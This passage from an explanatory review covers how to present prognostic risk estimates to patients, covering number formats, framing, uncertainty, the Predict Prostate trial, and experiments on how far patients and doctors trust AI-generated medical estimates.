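A full array on its own instead makes a risk seem smaller than the bare number does. Adding one to a count doesn't change how large the risk seems. Whether arrays improve understanding is less clear, as five findings on whether they help people find or remember a single probability are inconsistent. But Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding a graphic to the numbers makes the calculation easier when people compare two risks.

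People remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks, and they can more easily tell which of two risks is larger when the coloured figures are grouped instead of scattered. Animation and interactive features do not seem to change how people see the risk.

### Words such as "rare" and "common"

The European Commission has assigned fixed meanings to the words that describe how often drug side effects occur. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but most readers think the word means a higher risk. In *Words or numbers?* (2014), Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials and found that people overestimate the risk of side effects when it is described in words instead of numbers.

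These findings do not apply directly to prognosis. The European terms cover fairly small risks, whereas a doctor may have to describe a 60% chance of dying. Other words also change how people see a risk, but the direction is hard to predict. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues include, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. This is a single finding of moderate credibility, but if it holds for prognosis, a doctor who says "there's a fair chance this will shorten your life" may reassure a patient whose risk is high.

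Leaving out the probability also affects how patients rate a risk. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* describes an experiment about extra treatment after breast cancer surgery. Women who received no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment at 7.34 on average, compared with 6.44 among women who saw the probabilities in a graphic. The format made no significant difference to the treatment they said they would choose.

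Most patients in these studies prefer numbers, or numbers with words, to words alone. Eight of 13 findings showed this, while two showed a preference for words. *Verbal Probability Terms* recommends pairing each word with a numerical range, but Bonner and colleagues warn that this may lead people to overestimate a risk. Ancker's team had three usable findings on this, and they conflict. A doctor loses little by giving the number first and leaving out the adjective.

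### Survival or death, absolute or relative

Gain framing states the chance of the good outcome ("90 out of 100 survive"), and loss framing states the chance of the bad one ("10 out of 100 die"). People tend to think a bad outcome is more likely with loss framing, although half of the eight main findings showed no such effect. The evidence is more consistent for good outcomes, as all 11 findings showed that people think a treatment is more likely to succeed when they are told its chance of success instead of its chance of failure.

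Framing can also change a choice. In a well-known problem, 600 people have a disease and there are two programmes. One will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Many people choose the certain option. When researchers instead say that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, more people choose the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

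Bonner and colleagues recommend formats that show both how many people are affected and how many are not. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and a patient who hears both numbers may still remember only one.

Relative risk causes a different problem because it leaves out the baseline risk. A treatment that lowers the risk of dying within a year from 40 out of 100 to 20 and one that lowers it from 4 to 2 both halve the risk, but the first saves 20 people in every 100 and the second saves two. Benda and colleagues found that presenting a relative difference makes a treatment seem more effective and makes people more willing to have it. This matters for AI prognosis because the scores from Cox models are also relative. A patient who is told that their risk is twice the average needs to know the average for that to be useful.

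People also worry less about a side effect when the doctor states the added risk separately ("10 out of 100, plus 3 more with the drug") than when the doctor gives both totals ("10 out of 100 without it and 13 out of 100 with it"). The evidence for this is moderate and comes from two findings. Both versions are accurate, but with the first the patient doesn't have to work out the difference.

### Agreement with the 2021 standards

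Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues compared their review with all 35 IPDAS recommendations on presenting probabilities and found no evidence that contradicts any of them. The evidence strongly supports using full icon arrays and keeping the same denominator throughout, as well as the warnings against vague words, "1 in X" and relative risk. Support is weaker for putting a number in context or adding a label such as "high risk". Of fifteen findings on telling people the average risk alongside their own, about half showed some effect and the rest showed none. Labels may amplify people's reactions, according to one experiment in which researchers called test results "normal" or "positive".

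The two projects are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Zikmund-Fisher helped lead the IPDAS work on probabilities, and both teams drew on the same literature. The systematic search is still a useful check on the IPDAS update, because the experts who wrote that update chose which studies to discuss.

Bonner and colleagues mention experiments in which people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, saw a risk as higher when it was given as a count instead of a percentage. But none of the five findings that Ancker's team considered a clean comparison showed a significant difference. This removes one reason to worry about counts, though it doesn't contradict the IPDAS recommendations, which accept both formats.

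There is much less evidence on behaviour than on impressions. Of more than 460 findings in Part 2 of the single-probability review, 67 concern what people did or intended to do, and most of these rely on self-reports. Ancker and colleagues name only three things with moderate or strong evidence of an effect: "1 in X", framing, and anecdotes about other patients. Their detailed results add a fourth, using words instead of numbers. People are less willing to take a drug when its side effects are described as "rare" than when they are said to affect 0.1% of patients. Only one finding on framing concerns actual behaviour and not just intentions.

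A doctor can therefore expect a good format to prevent some misunderstandings, but cannot assume that it will change what a patient does. Most of these experiments also did not involve personal forecasts from a prediction model. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* found two studies in which health professionals thought personalised estimates would help patients, but none that tested how to present them.

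### Telling patients how uncertain the estimate is

Bonner and colleagues report that people often have a limited grasp of chance and of the uncertainty in the estimate itself. They advise caution about giving ranges, which can be unpleasant to hear and hard to understand, and say the best method is still unknown.

The experiments give more reason to present ranges carefully than to leave them out. People may find it slightly harder to answer questions about "8 to 12%" than about "10%", but the evidence is weak. In the best of the three studies Ancker and colleagues cite, the people who saw a range had to report its highest value, which was a different task from the one given to people who saw a single number.

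Twelve findings compare a single estimate with a range or a graph of the uncertainty. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference. The width of the range may explain part of this disagreement, because in one experiment a wide confidence interval made a risk seem larger but a narrow one did not. The same researchers found that people trusted the estimate less when the interval was wide. Two other studies found no effect of intervals on trust, and Ancker and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient.

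The result for wide intervals comes from only one study of moderate credibility, but this result is the most important one for individual prognosis. In the heart attack models, the interval for one patient can run from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who reads that out may lose some of the patient's trust, which could be the right outcome, because an estimate that uncertain does not deserve much trust.

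The alternative is a caveat in words, such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person". Three findings showed that such caveats do not change how large a risk seems, and one of the studies also found no effect on worry. The reviewers grade this evidence as moderate in one table and weak in another. The result may mean that caveats are harmless, or that people do not take them in. A doctor who needs the patient to understand the uncertainty should therefore ask the patient to explain it back.

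How much a clinician should say about uncertainty depends on the decision. If a patient would choose the same treatment whether the risk was 15% or 30%, a short caveat is enough. If the choice would change within that range, the patient needs to hear the range, even if it is harder to follow. Benda's team found no studies of how to convey uncertainty when people compare two risks, which patients have to do when choosing between treatments.

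### Turning a median into three scenarios

Many patients ask how long they have, and a probability of dying within a year doesn't quite answer them. Doctors often reply with the median survival time, by which half of a group has died. A patient who hears "12 months" can easily take it as the date they will die, although half the group will live longer.

Some cancer specialists turn the median survival time into worst-case, typical and best-case scenarios. Under the usual rule of thumb, about 10% of patients die within a quarter of the median, about half live for between half and double the median, and about 10% live for at least three times the median. The remaining 30% or so fall between these scenarios.

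The rule is an approximation, and it is easy to check against the simplest survival model, in which the death rate among those still alive stays constant:

share still alive at time *t* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ median)

With a median of 12 months, the share alive after three months is 0.5^0.25, or 84%, so 16% have died.

| Scenario | Multiple of the median | Time if the median is 12 months | Share of patients, rule of thumb | Share of patients, constant death rate |
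|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to a quarter | Up to 3 months | 10% | 16% |
| Typical | Half to double | 6 to 24 months | 50% | 46% |
| Best case | Three times or more | 36 months or more | 10% | 12.5% |

The rule fits reasonably well except at the short end. With a constant death rate, 10% of patients would die within about 1.8 months, so a worst case of three months is too optimistic. The error would be larger for patients whose risk is highest at the start, such as just after an emergency admission. If a model gives a full survival curve that has been checked on similar patients, the doctor can read off the times at which 90%, 75%, 25% and 10% of patients are still alive instead of using the multiples.

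For a median survival of 12 months, the doctor might say, "If 100 people were in your situation, the 10 who did worst would die within about three months. About 50 would live between six months and two years, and the 10 who did best would live three years or more." This lets the patient plan for a shorter survival while realistically hoping for a longer one.

There is little evidence that patients understand this better. Ancker and colleagues cite one experiment, by Kiely and others, in which people preferred a chart of the three scenarios to a median survival time in numbers, but it is unclear how much they preferred the chart itself rather than the scenarios. Bonner and colleagues say that little research compares ways of describing risk over time.

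The scenarios also reflect only chance variation in survival around the median, not uncertainty about the median itself. If another sound model put the median at 18 months, the best case would start at 54 months instead of 36. Some patients have no median to multiply. When three quarters of a group are alive at the end of the period a model covers, clinicians cannot use it to estimate when half will have died, and can honestly give only a probability of survival.

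### From a model's output to a spoken statement

An invented patient is in that position. She is 71, has just had hospital treatment for heart failure, and has asked her doctor what the next year might hold. The hospital's model uses her age, blood tests and heart scan to estimate her risk of dying within a year of going home. It is a logistic regression, and its raw output for her is a score of −1.17. The software converts this into a probability:

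1 ÷ (1 + exp(1.17)) = 0.2369

The screen shows "23.69%" and, below it, an uncertainty interval of 14% to 36%. Before using the number, the doctor needs to know whether the model is calibrated at this hospital. The hospital has checked 300 earlier patients with estimates between 20% and 28%, and 72 of them, or 24%, died within a year. The estimate is good enough to discuss. The doctor says:

> "I've used a computer program to help answer your question about the next year. It's based on the records of people who went home from nine hospitals after treatment for heart failure. Imagine 100 of those people whose age, blood tests and heart scan were much like yours. Within a year of going home, about 25 of them would have died and about 75 would still be alive. I can't tell you which group you'd be in, and the real number could be quite a bit lower or higher than 25. The program doesn't take into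 account that you were walking two miles a day before this, or how you'll do on the tablets you started on Monday. Those things could matter, but I can't say by how much."

The doctor gives the risk over a year because the patient asked about a year and the model estimates one-year risk. The doctor also says when the year starts. Without a time period, a patient could take "a 25% chance of dying" to mean this month or ever. The doctor can't multiply the figure by five to get a five-year risk, because that would give 125%.

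The doctor rounds 23.69% to 25 out of 100 because the interval is too wide for the difference to matter, and because whole numbers are easier to remember. "One in four" would be shorter but would probably make the risk seem larger. A denominator of 100 also lets the doctor state later comparisons in the same terms. If a new device would reduce the deaths from 25 to 20, the doctor can say that five more people out of 100 would be alive after a year, rather than that the device cuts the risk by a fifth.

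The doctor states the chances of death and survival in the same sentence so that the patient does not hear only one of them. While speaking, the doctor could show an icon array of 100 human figures, with 25 coloured ones grouped together and 75 plain ones. The doctor does not call the risk "high", since the label might alarm the patient further without telling her anything. The doctor also does not mention a previous patient who did well, since anecdotes can influence patients more than numbers do.

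Describing the comparison group takes two sentences, a large share of a short statement, but naming the age, blood tests and scan lets the patient notice details that would be missed if the statement only said "people like you".

The phrase "quite a bit lower or higher" is simple but vague. If the patient were deciding about the device and would want it only if her risk were above 20%, the doctor should give her the interval of 14% to 36%, because her risk could be above or below 20%.

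The last two sentences name specific information the model lacks, because she may overlook a general warning about uncertainty. The doctor does not lower the estimate to allow for the walking. Fitter patients may well do better, but her blood tests and scan may already reflect some of that advantage, and the doctor has no data on how much remains. Each of these choices has some support from experiments or reasoning, but the experiments mostly changed one feature at a time, so the whole statement would need its own trial, like the one researchers ran for Predict Prostate.

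## Predict Prostate: a trial of showing patients their own prognosis

Predict Prostate is a free website that estimates how likely a man with newly diagnosed prostate cancer is to be alive in 10 and 15 years. Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed it for men whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate. Many of these men can choose between radical treatment (surgery or radiotherapy intended to cure the cancer) and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. Radical treatment can cause incontinence, bowel trouble and sexual problems, so the choice depends partly on how much treatment improves a man's chance of survival.

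The model dates from 2019 and uses conventional statistics, not machine learning. Its developers tested it in two randomised studies, one with patients and one with clinicians.

### How the tool estimates survival

In *Individual prognosis at diagnosis in nonmetastatic prostate cancer* (2019), Thurtle, Greenberg and colleagues used the records of 10,089 men diagnosed in eastern England between 2000 and 2010. Within 15 years of diagnosis, 1,202 had died of prostate cancer and 2,627 of other causes. The researchers fitted a separate Cox model to each kind of death.

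The cancer model uses the man's age, the stage and grade of his tumour, his blood level of PSA (a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer), the share of his biopsy samples that contained cancer, and his treatment. The model for other deaths uses only his age and whether he has another significant illness. The website now also has a question about BRCA gene mutations.

Because a man who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, the tool has to combine the two risks:

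share still alive = (1 − risk of death from prostate cancer) × (1 − risk of death from other causes)

Each risk in the formula is the chance of dying from one cause if the other did not exist. In the model, radical treatment halves the hazard of death from prostate cancer and leaves the hazard of death from other causes unchanged. For a hypothetical man with a 15-year risk of 12% from prostate cancer and 35% from other causes, the chance of being alive without radical treatment is 0.88 × 0.65, or 57%. Halving the cancer hazard lowers the 12% to about 6%, which raises his chance of being alive to 61%. Among 100 such men, treatment would prevent about five deaths from prostate cancer, but one of those five men would die of something else within the 15 years, so four more men would be alive at the end.

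The halving is the least certain part of the model, because it comes from men whose treatment was not assigned at random. If doctors tended to operate on healthier men, some of the apparent benefit may come from those men's better health. Randomised trials had already found conservative management no worse than radical treatment for many early cancers, so some men may gain less than the tool estimates.

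The model performed well on 3,026 men the researchers had set aside for testing, with a C-index of 0.84 for prostate cancer deaths. It predicted 1,165 deaths from all causes over 15 years, and 1,166 occurred, but it overestimated deaths from prostate cancer (413 predicted, 360 observed). *Comparative performance and external validation of the multivariable PREDICT Prostate tool* later found good discrimination and calibration in 69,206 Swedish men. According to the website, the model's estimates are less reliable for higher-risk cancers, because few men with such cancers in its data went without radical treatment.

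### The trial in eight UK centres

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers recruited newly diagnosed men for whom both surveillance and radical treatment were reasonable options. *Clinical impact of the Predict Prostate risk communication tool* (Madaan, Thurtle and colleagues, 2021) analyses 145 of them, with a median age of 67. An earlier preprint by Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues covers all 156 enrolled men in more detail.

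Every man received his hospital's usual information and counselling. At a separate appointment, the researchers randomly assigned him either to fill in a questionnaire straight away or to see Predict Prostate first. If he was shown Predict Prostate, a trained researcher entered his details and explained the results from a script, without giving clinical advice. The script in the trial's 2018 registration with ISRCTN follows much of the advice on number formats. It gives the number of men out of 100 who die of prostate cancer, the number who die of other causes and the number who survive, followed by the sentence "At this moment we cannot say to which group you will belong."

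The main measure was the Decisional Conflict Scale, which runs from 0 to 100. A high score means a person feels unsure about a choice, or poorly informed or supported in making it. The average was 16.1 among men who saw the tool, 26% lower than the 21.7 among those who did not. Men who saw the tool also scored better on uncertainty, support and clarity about personal values. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

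This benefit is modest, since 5.6 points is small on a 100-point scale and neither group was very conflicted to begin with. Some of it may have come from the extra attention, because a researcher explained the results to the men in the tool group, and the control group had no equivalent session. Nobody could be blinded, and several of the tool's developers helped run the trial.

### What the men believed about their risk

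The tool had a larger effect on the men's beliefs. The preprint compares their average answers with the model's average estimates for the same men.

| Outcome over 15 years, per 100 men | Men not shown the tool | Men shown the tool | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die of prostate cancer | 42 | 22 | 7 to 8 |
| Die of other causes | 50 | 34 | 34 to 35 |
| Extra men alive because of radical treatment | 51 | 35 | About 4 |

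Men who had not seen the tool thought they were about five times as likely to die of prostate cancer as the model estimated, and their estimates of the treatment's benefit were even less accurate. In the group that saw the tool, 57% said the risk of dying from the cancer was lower than they had expected.

The correction was incomplete, since men who had just seen an average estimate of about 7 in 100 still put their risk at 22 in 100. Some may have remembered the number but not believed it applied to them. Others probably misread the question about treatment, because the average answers in both groups imply that treatment would save more men than the cancer would kill, which is impossible.

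The men also seem to have been unaware of how wrong they were. In the preprint, the only subscale of the Decisional Conflict Scale that did not differ significantly between the groups was the one that measures how informed people feel. The control group scored 16 out of 100 on it, a low score, which means that on average these men felt well informed. A doctor who asks "Do you have all the information you need?" could get a sincere yes from a man who has overestimated his risk fivefold.

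### Why the trial cannot settle whether treatment changed

In the tool group, 36% of men said seeing the estimates made them less likely to choose radical treatment. In the preprint, 15% said it made them more likely to. Yet the treatments men received did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect on treatment. The researchers chose its size to detect a change in decisional conflict. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 72 men in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in radical treatment only if the fall is very large, such as from 50% to 28%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 men in each group. David Thurtle, who led the study, told Reuters Health in 2021 that the question needed "a far larger trial".

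The design also made an effect harder to find. The men saw the tool at a separate appointment after their diagnosis, when some had probably already made up their minds. Men in the control group could look up the website at home before their treatment began.

Two later studies at Cambridge's main hospital looked at actual treatment, but neither was randomised. *Incorporating the NICE Cambridge Prognostic Groups and Predict Prostate* (Gnanapragasam and Thankapannair, 2025) compared men before and after the hospital made the tool part of a structured clinic. In the second-lowest of five risk groups, 25 of 46 men (54%) chose radical treatment in 2018, compared with 12 of 33 (36%) in 2023 and 11 of 31 (35%) in 2024. With so few men, chance could explain the fall. The clinic also gave men written information and a few days to decide, so the tool was only one of several changes.

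Pandiaraja, Pryle and colleagues (2023), in *Utilisation and impact of predict prostate on decision‐making among clinicians and patients*, found that 34% of men in the same risk group had their prostate removed if the hospital's cancer team had used the tool, compared with 54% if it had not. However, these percentages match only the men who went on to a surgical clinic (25 of 74 and 58 of 107), and the team sent more men there when it used the tool. Among all the men the team discussed, 27% had the operation when it used the tool and 34% when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study did not count radiotherapy.

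### Clinicians overestimated the benefit too

Clinicians, who shape many of their patients' expectations, were also too pessimistic about the disease and too optimistic about treatment. Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer*, recruited 190 clinicians, mostly urologists, and showed them 12 invented patients online. Each clinician assessed six from clinical details alone and then six with Predict Prostate's estimates added. They randomly split the clinicians into two groups so that, for each patient, one group saw the estimates and the other did not.

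Without the model, the clinicians' average estimates were 1.9 times the model's for deaths from prostate cancer and 5.4 times the model's for how much radical treatment improves survival. This comparison treats the model as correct, which it may not be. But the clinicians' answers also implied that treatment prevents well over 75% of deaths from the cancer, a larger effect than the randomised trials support.

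When clinicians saw the model's estimates, they became less likely to recommend radical treatment for 11 of the 12 patients, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. For a 75-year-old man with a small, slow-growing tumour, the average likelihood of recommending it fell from 32.5% to 19.1%. Yet most clinicians said the estimates were similar to what they had expected.

The clinicians were answering questions about imaginary patients and may act differently in a real clinic. The experiment also can't distinguish a justified change of mind from over-reliance, because a clinician who accepted any number on the screen would have responded the same way.

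### Consent after a mistaken fear is corrected

A man who thinks surgery will save 51 men in 100 may readily accept a risk of incontinence. If the true figure is about four, he has accepted that risk for a much smaller benefit than he believes. His consent form would look the same in either case, and his doctor may have described the operation and its side effects accurately, but he lacked a realistic idea of what would happen without surgery.

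Surgery can still be the right choice once that belief is corrected. In the trial, 84% of the men rated the chance of dying from prostate cancer as important or very important to their decision, 77% said the same of urinary problems, and 64% said it of the thought of living with untreated cancer. A man who knows that treatment adds only four survivors per 100 may still want it because he could not bear to leave the cancer alone. The tool is therefore better judged by whether men who choose or decline surgery know roughly what they are gaining and giving up than by whether fewer men have surgery.

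If Predict Prostate overstates the benefit of treatment, it does so for everyone who uses it, whereas the errors in clinicians' own guesses vary from patient to patient. Murugesan Manoharan, a cancer surgeon in Miami, told Reuters Health that the tool should not be applied universally, because its data come from one region with a public health system.

### Newer trials, including AI tools

BeSpoke Decision Support (NCT07135271), run by University College London, is the trial closest to a direct successor. Its website gives men personalised estimates of cancer control and side effects for four options, including focal therapy, which treats only part of the prostate, whereas Predict Prostate gives every man the same side-effect figures. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the registry entry, the trial aims to recruit 346 men and will record the treatment they choose, though its main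 outcome is again decisional conflict. At that size, it could reliably detect a fall in radical treatment from 50% to about 35%, but could miss a smaller one. Follow-up is due to run until June 2028.

A similar trial has tested an AI tool with patients considering a knee replacement. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, analysed 201 patients at a clinic in Texas. Both groups received educational material. One group also answered questions about their preferences and saw personal estimates of benefit and complications from a machine learning model trained on more than 700,000 operations. That group scored higher on the quality of their decision (84 compared with 71 out of 100) and had less decisional conflict, while a similar share of each group had surgery.

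The result agrees with that of the Predict Prostate trial, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because the preference questions alone might have helped. Six to nine months later, the AI group also rated their knees 22 points better on a 100-point scale. Better information can't easily explain that difference when surgery rates were similar, which suggests that the groups differed in some other way.

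Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, tested a less direct approach with 76 kidney transplant patients in Berlin. The AI estimated each patient's risk of losing the transplant within a year, but only doctors could see the result, in a separate tab of the medical record. About 40% of patients in each group recalled discussing what would happen if the transplant failed. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.92. However, all except one doctor reported using it in at most 30% of visits, so the trial provides almost no evidence of what patients would do with the estimate.

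### Patients with a poor outlook

Most men got good news from Predict Prostate. In the preprint, only 6% of those who saw the tool, or about five men, said their risk of dying from prostate cancer was higher than they had expected. The trial found that the tool did not raise anxiety, but this is very little evidence about how people react to bad news. The trial also measured anxiety only once, at the same appointment. The tool is not meant for cancer that has spread, where someone who had hoped for years may learn that they probably have months to live.

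Clinicians may also use such a tool differently when the outlook is poor. Van de Water, Kuijper and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training*, gave 31 Dutch clinicians training and a tool for stomach and oesophageal cancer, and recorded them talking to actors playing patients. The clinicians became significantly more precise about survival when the cancer was curable, and more precise about side effects when it was incurable.

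Better explanations do not always change what seriously ill patients believe. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, includes a trial with 457 patients in which nurses built a relationship with each patient before exploring how the patient saw their illness. The nurses' approach made no difference to patients' understanding of their prognosis. In another trial, booklets and videos that covered life expectancy made no difference overall, though patients with pancreatic cancer gave more accurate estimates.

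A trial planned at the Mayo Clinic in the United States may provide evidence about patients whose outlook is worse than that of most men in the Predict Prostate trial. Bandi, Branda and colleagues (2026), in *Encounter tool for Shared Decision Making about Adjuvant Treatment of Lung Cancer*, plan to use an icon array to show people who have had lung cancer surgery their risk of dying within five years. They will measure knowledge and decisional conflict but do not list anxiety as an outcome.

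## Experiments on how far patients and doctors trust an AI's estimate

Clinicians became less likely to recommend radical treatment after seeing Predict Prostate's estimates. They were right to change their minds if the estimates were sound, but otherwise this was over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers call over-reliance by professionals automation bias.

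To tell over-reliance from deserved trust, researchers have to include some outputs they know are wrong. Users whose trust is well placed will accept the good outputs and reject the bad ones. Researchers can't tell over-reliance from deserved trust only by asking people whether they trust AI. People can also trust AI too little and reject an output that is better than their own judgement.

A wrong prognosis is harder to define than a wrong diagnosis. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 10% and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been good. Patients and doctors over-rely on a risk estimate when they trust a model that is poorly calibrated for similar patients, or when they treat a well-calibrated estimate as more certain than it is.

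Few experiments test how far people trust an AI's prognosis. Most use medical advice, scans or diagnoses, and the participants are usually members of the public imagining they are patients. The results are useful evidence about trust in medical AI generally, but people may react differently to a forecast of their own death.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people without medical training notice when an AI's answers are poor. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. Based on those ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

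In one experiment, 96 people rated answers from doctors and AI without knowing which were which. Doctors' answers averaged 3.85 on a five-point scale of trustworthiness, accurate AI answers 4.26 and low-accuracy AI answers 4.06. Participants called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors' answers.

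The MIT study's data do not support the claim in the headline of DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) that this trust held even when the AI was wrong. The differences between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers were not statistically significant. Participants also didn't know which answers came from AI, so they were not deferring to a machine. In a separate experiment, people who tried to guess the source were right only about half the time.

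"Low accuracy" was also a broad category, which included answers that one physician rated accurate and the other three rated "maybe". GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the 44% does not describe today's chatbots. Readers' trust barely fell when accuracy did, and that finding is more likely to last. They had little to judge by except how well an answer read. A patient given a percentage has even less to judge by, because 12% and 30% can look equally plausible.

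### Advice from a doctor, a calculator or an AI

Shekar and colleagues also varied the label on the answers, telling people that each came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

A cleaner test for prognosis would show everyone the same risk estimate and change only its stated source. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, came close, but they varied the source of a recommendation rather than of a risk estimate. They surveyed 1,185 American adults in 2024. Each person read six scenarios in which the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using an AI's risk prediction.

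People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The researchers report the differences as odds ratios. If, for illustration, 80 out of 100 people with an opinion would trust a doctor who used a risk calculator, the odds ratios imply that about 84 would trust a doctor alone and 70 would trust a doctor who used AI. The effect on whether people said they would follow the doctor's advice was smaller. If 80 out of 100 would probably follow the advice of a doctor with a calculator, about 77 would follow that of a doctor with AI.

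The wording may have caused some of this gap. Before the scenarios, participants read that a risk calculator's results can easily be explained but that an AI's cannot always be. In practice, the two categories overlap. A hospital could call the same logistic regression a "risk calculator" or "AI", and the choice might affect how much patients trust it.

The medical situation mattered more than the source. The odds that people would follow the advice were about a quarter as high in a heart failure scenario as in one about sepsis. Only the heart failure scenario had a low-risk prediction, and people had to decide whether to go home from the emergency room instead of being admitted. Reluctance to accept less care because of a reassuring prediction may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because people were nearly as reluctant to accept a psychiatric evaluation for depression.

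### When the AI and the doctor disagree

Madanay and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, found a similar preference for more care. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan. Each person read one of four versions of the result. A low-risk reading meant a 1–2% chance of cancer and another scan in six months. A medium-risk reading meant a 5–15% chance and more tests immediately.

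When a radiologist alone rated the risk as low, 63% of people followed the radiologist's advice to wait for a later scan. The figure was the same when an AI agreed, but fell to 47.9% when the AI rated the risk as medium. Average agreement with the radiologist also fell, from 4.57 to 4.01 on a six-point scale, and people rated the radiologist lower as a provider. Those who generally want as much medical care as possible disagreed with the radiologist most.

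When the readings were reversed, so that the radiologist saw more risk than the AI, 64.5% followed the radiologist. Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may not face the same penalty for recommending more testing than the AI does. But no group read a medium-risk result from a radiologist alone, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen immediate tests without the AI's reassurance. If 80% would have, the AI's lower reading also drew people away from the radiologist.

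Participants who sided with the AI were not necessarily relying on it too much, since they could not know which reading was correct and an extra scan is a reasonable precaution against a 5–15% chance of cancer. The experiment did use numbers, but for whether cancer was already present, not how long someone would live. If the result carries over to prognosis, doctors are most likely to lose a patient's confidence when they think the model is too pessimistic.

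Penn State's university news story *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence, from an online consultation in which an AI played the doctor. When a second AI disagreed, only participants who found the simulated doctor human-like thought the medical facts were less certain and the doctor was lazier. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might differ, for example because its data came from a different population.

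### What makes people accept an AI-assisted visit

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied which facts about an AI make people willing to use it. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two such visits. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit.

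| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
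| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 points |

The AI's accuracy had the largest effect on trust, which is encouraging because trust should depend on accuracy. A warning that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference compared with no information about the data. Perhaps people who were told nothing already assumed that the data was unrepresentative.

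Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found a similar gap when they asked 340 patients about an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight and evidence of added benefit each made patients 14 to 19% more likely to trust the device. External validation mattered less to them, although it is one of the most important things to know about a prediction model. Doctors who want patients' trust to be well placed may therefore have to explain what external validation is and why it matters.

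### Doctors and a false classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that an AI is wrong when they can see what happens to their patients. The participants, recruited online, said they were practising doctors. Each saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time, decided whether to give an invented drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the two groups responded identically.

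The experiment ran twice, first with 105 doctors and a drug that worked, then with 118 doctors and a drug that did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
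|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients the doctors treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors' treatment choices made the error harder to see. With the working drug, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others, so about 19 treated patients recovered in the first group and 12 in the second. Anyone who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would have thought the classification was right.

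The doctors may have misjudged the useless drug less than their ratings suggest. Ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are both close to 70, so some doctors may have reported how many treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped. But that would not explain why ratings were about 20 points lower in the other group. Treated patients recovered just as often there, so the difference came from the label.

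Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been sensibly deferring to an outside system, since they knew nothing about the disease and hadn't been told whether the AI was validated. This is a fair defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The effect may also not be specific to AI. The results were much the same in an earlier version with members of the public, where the researchers did not present the classification as AI-based.

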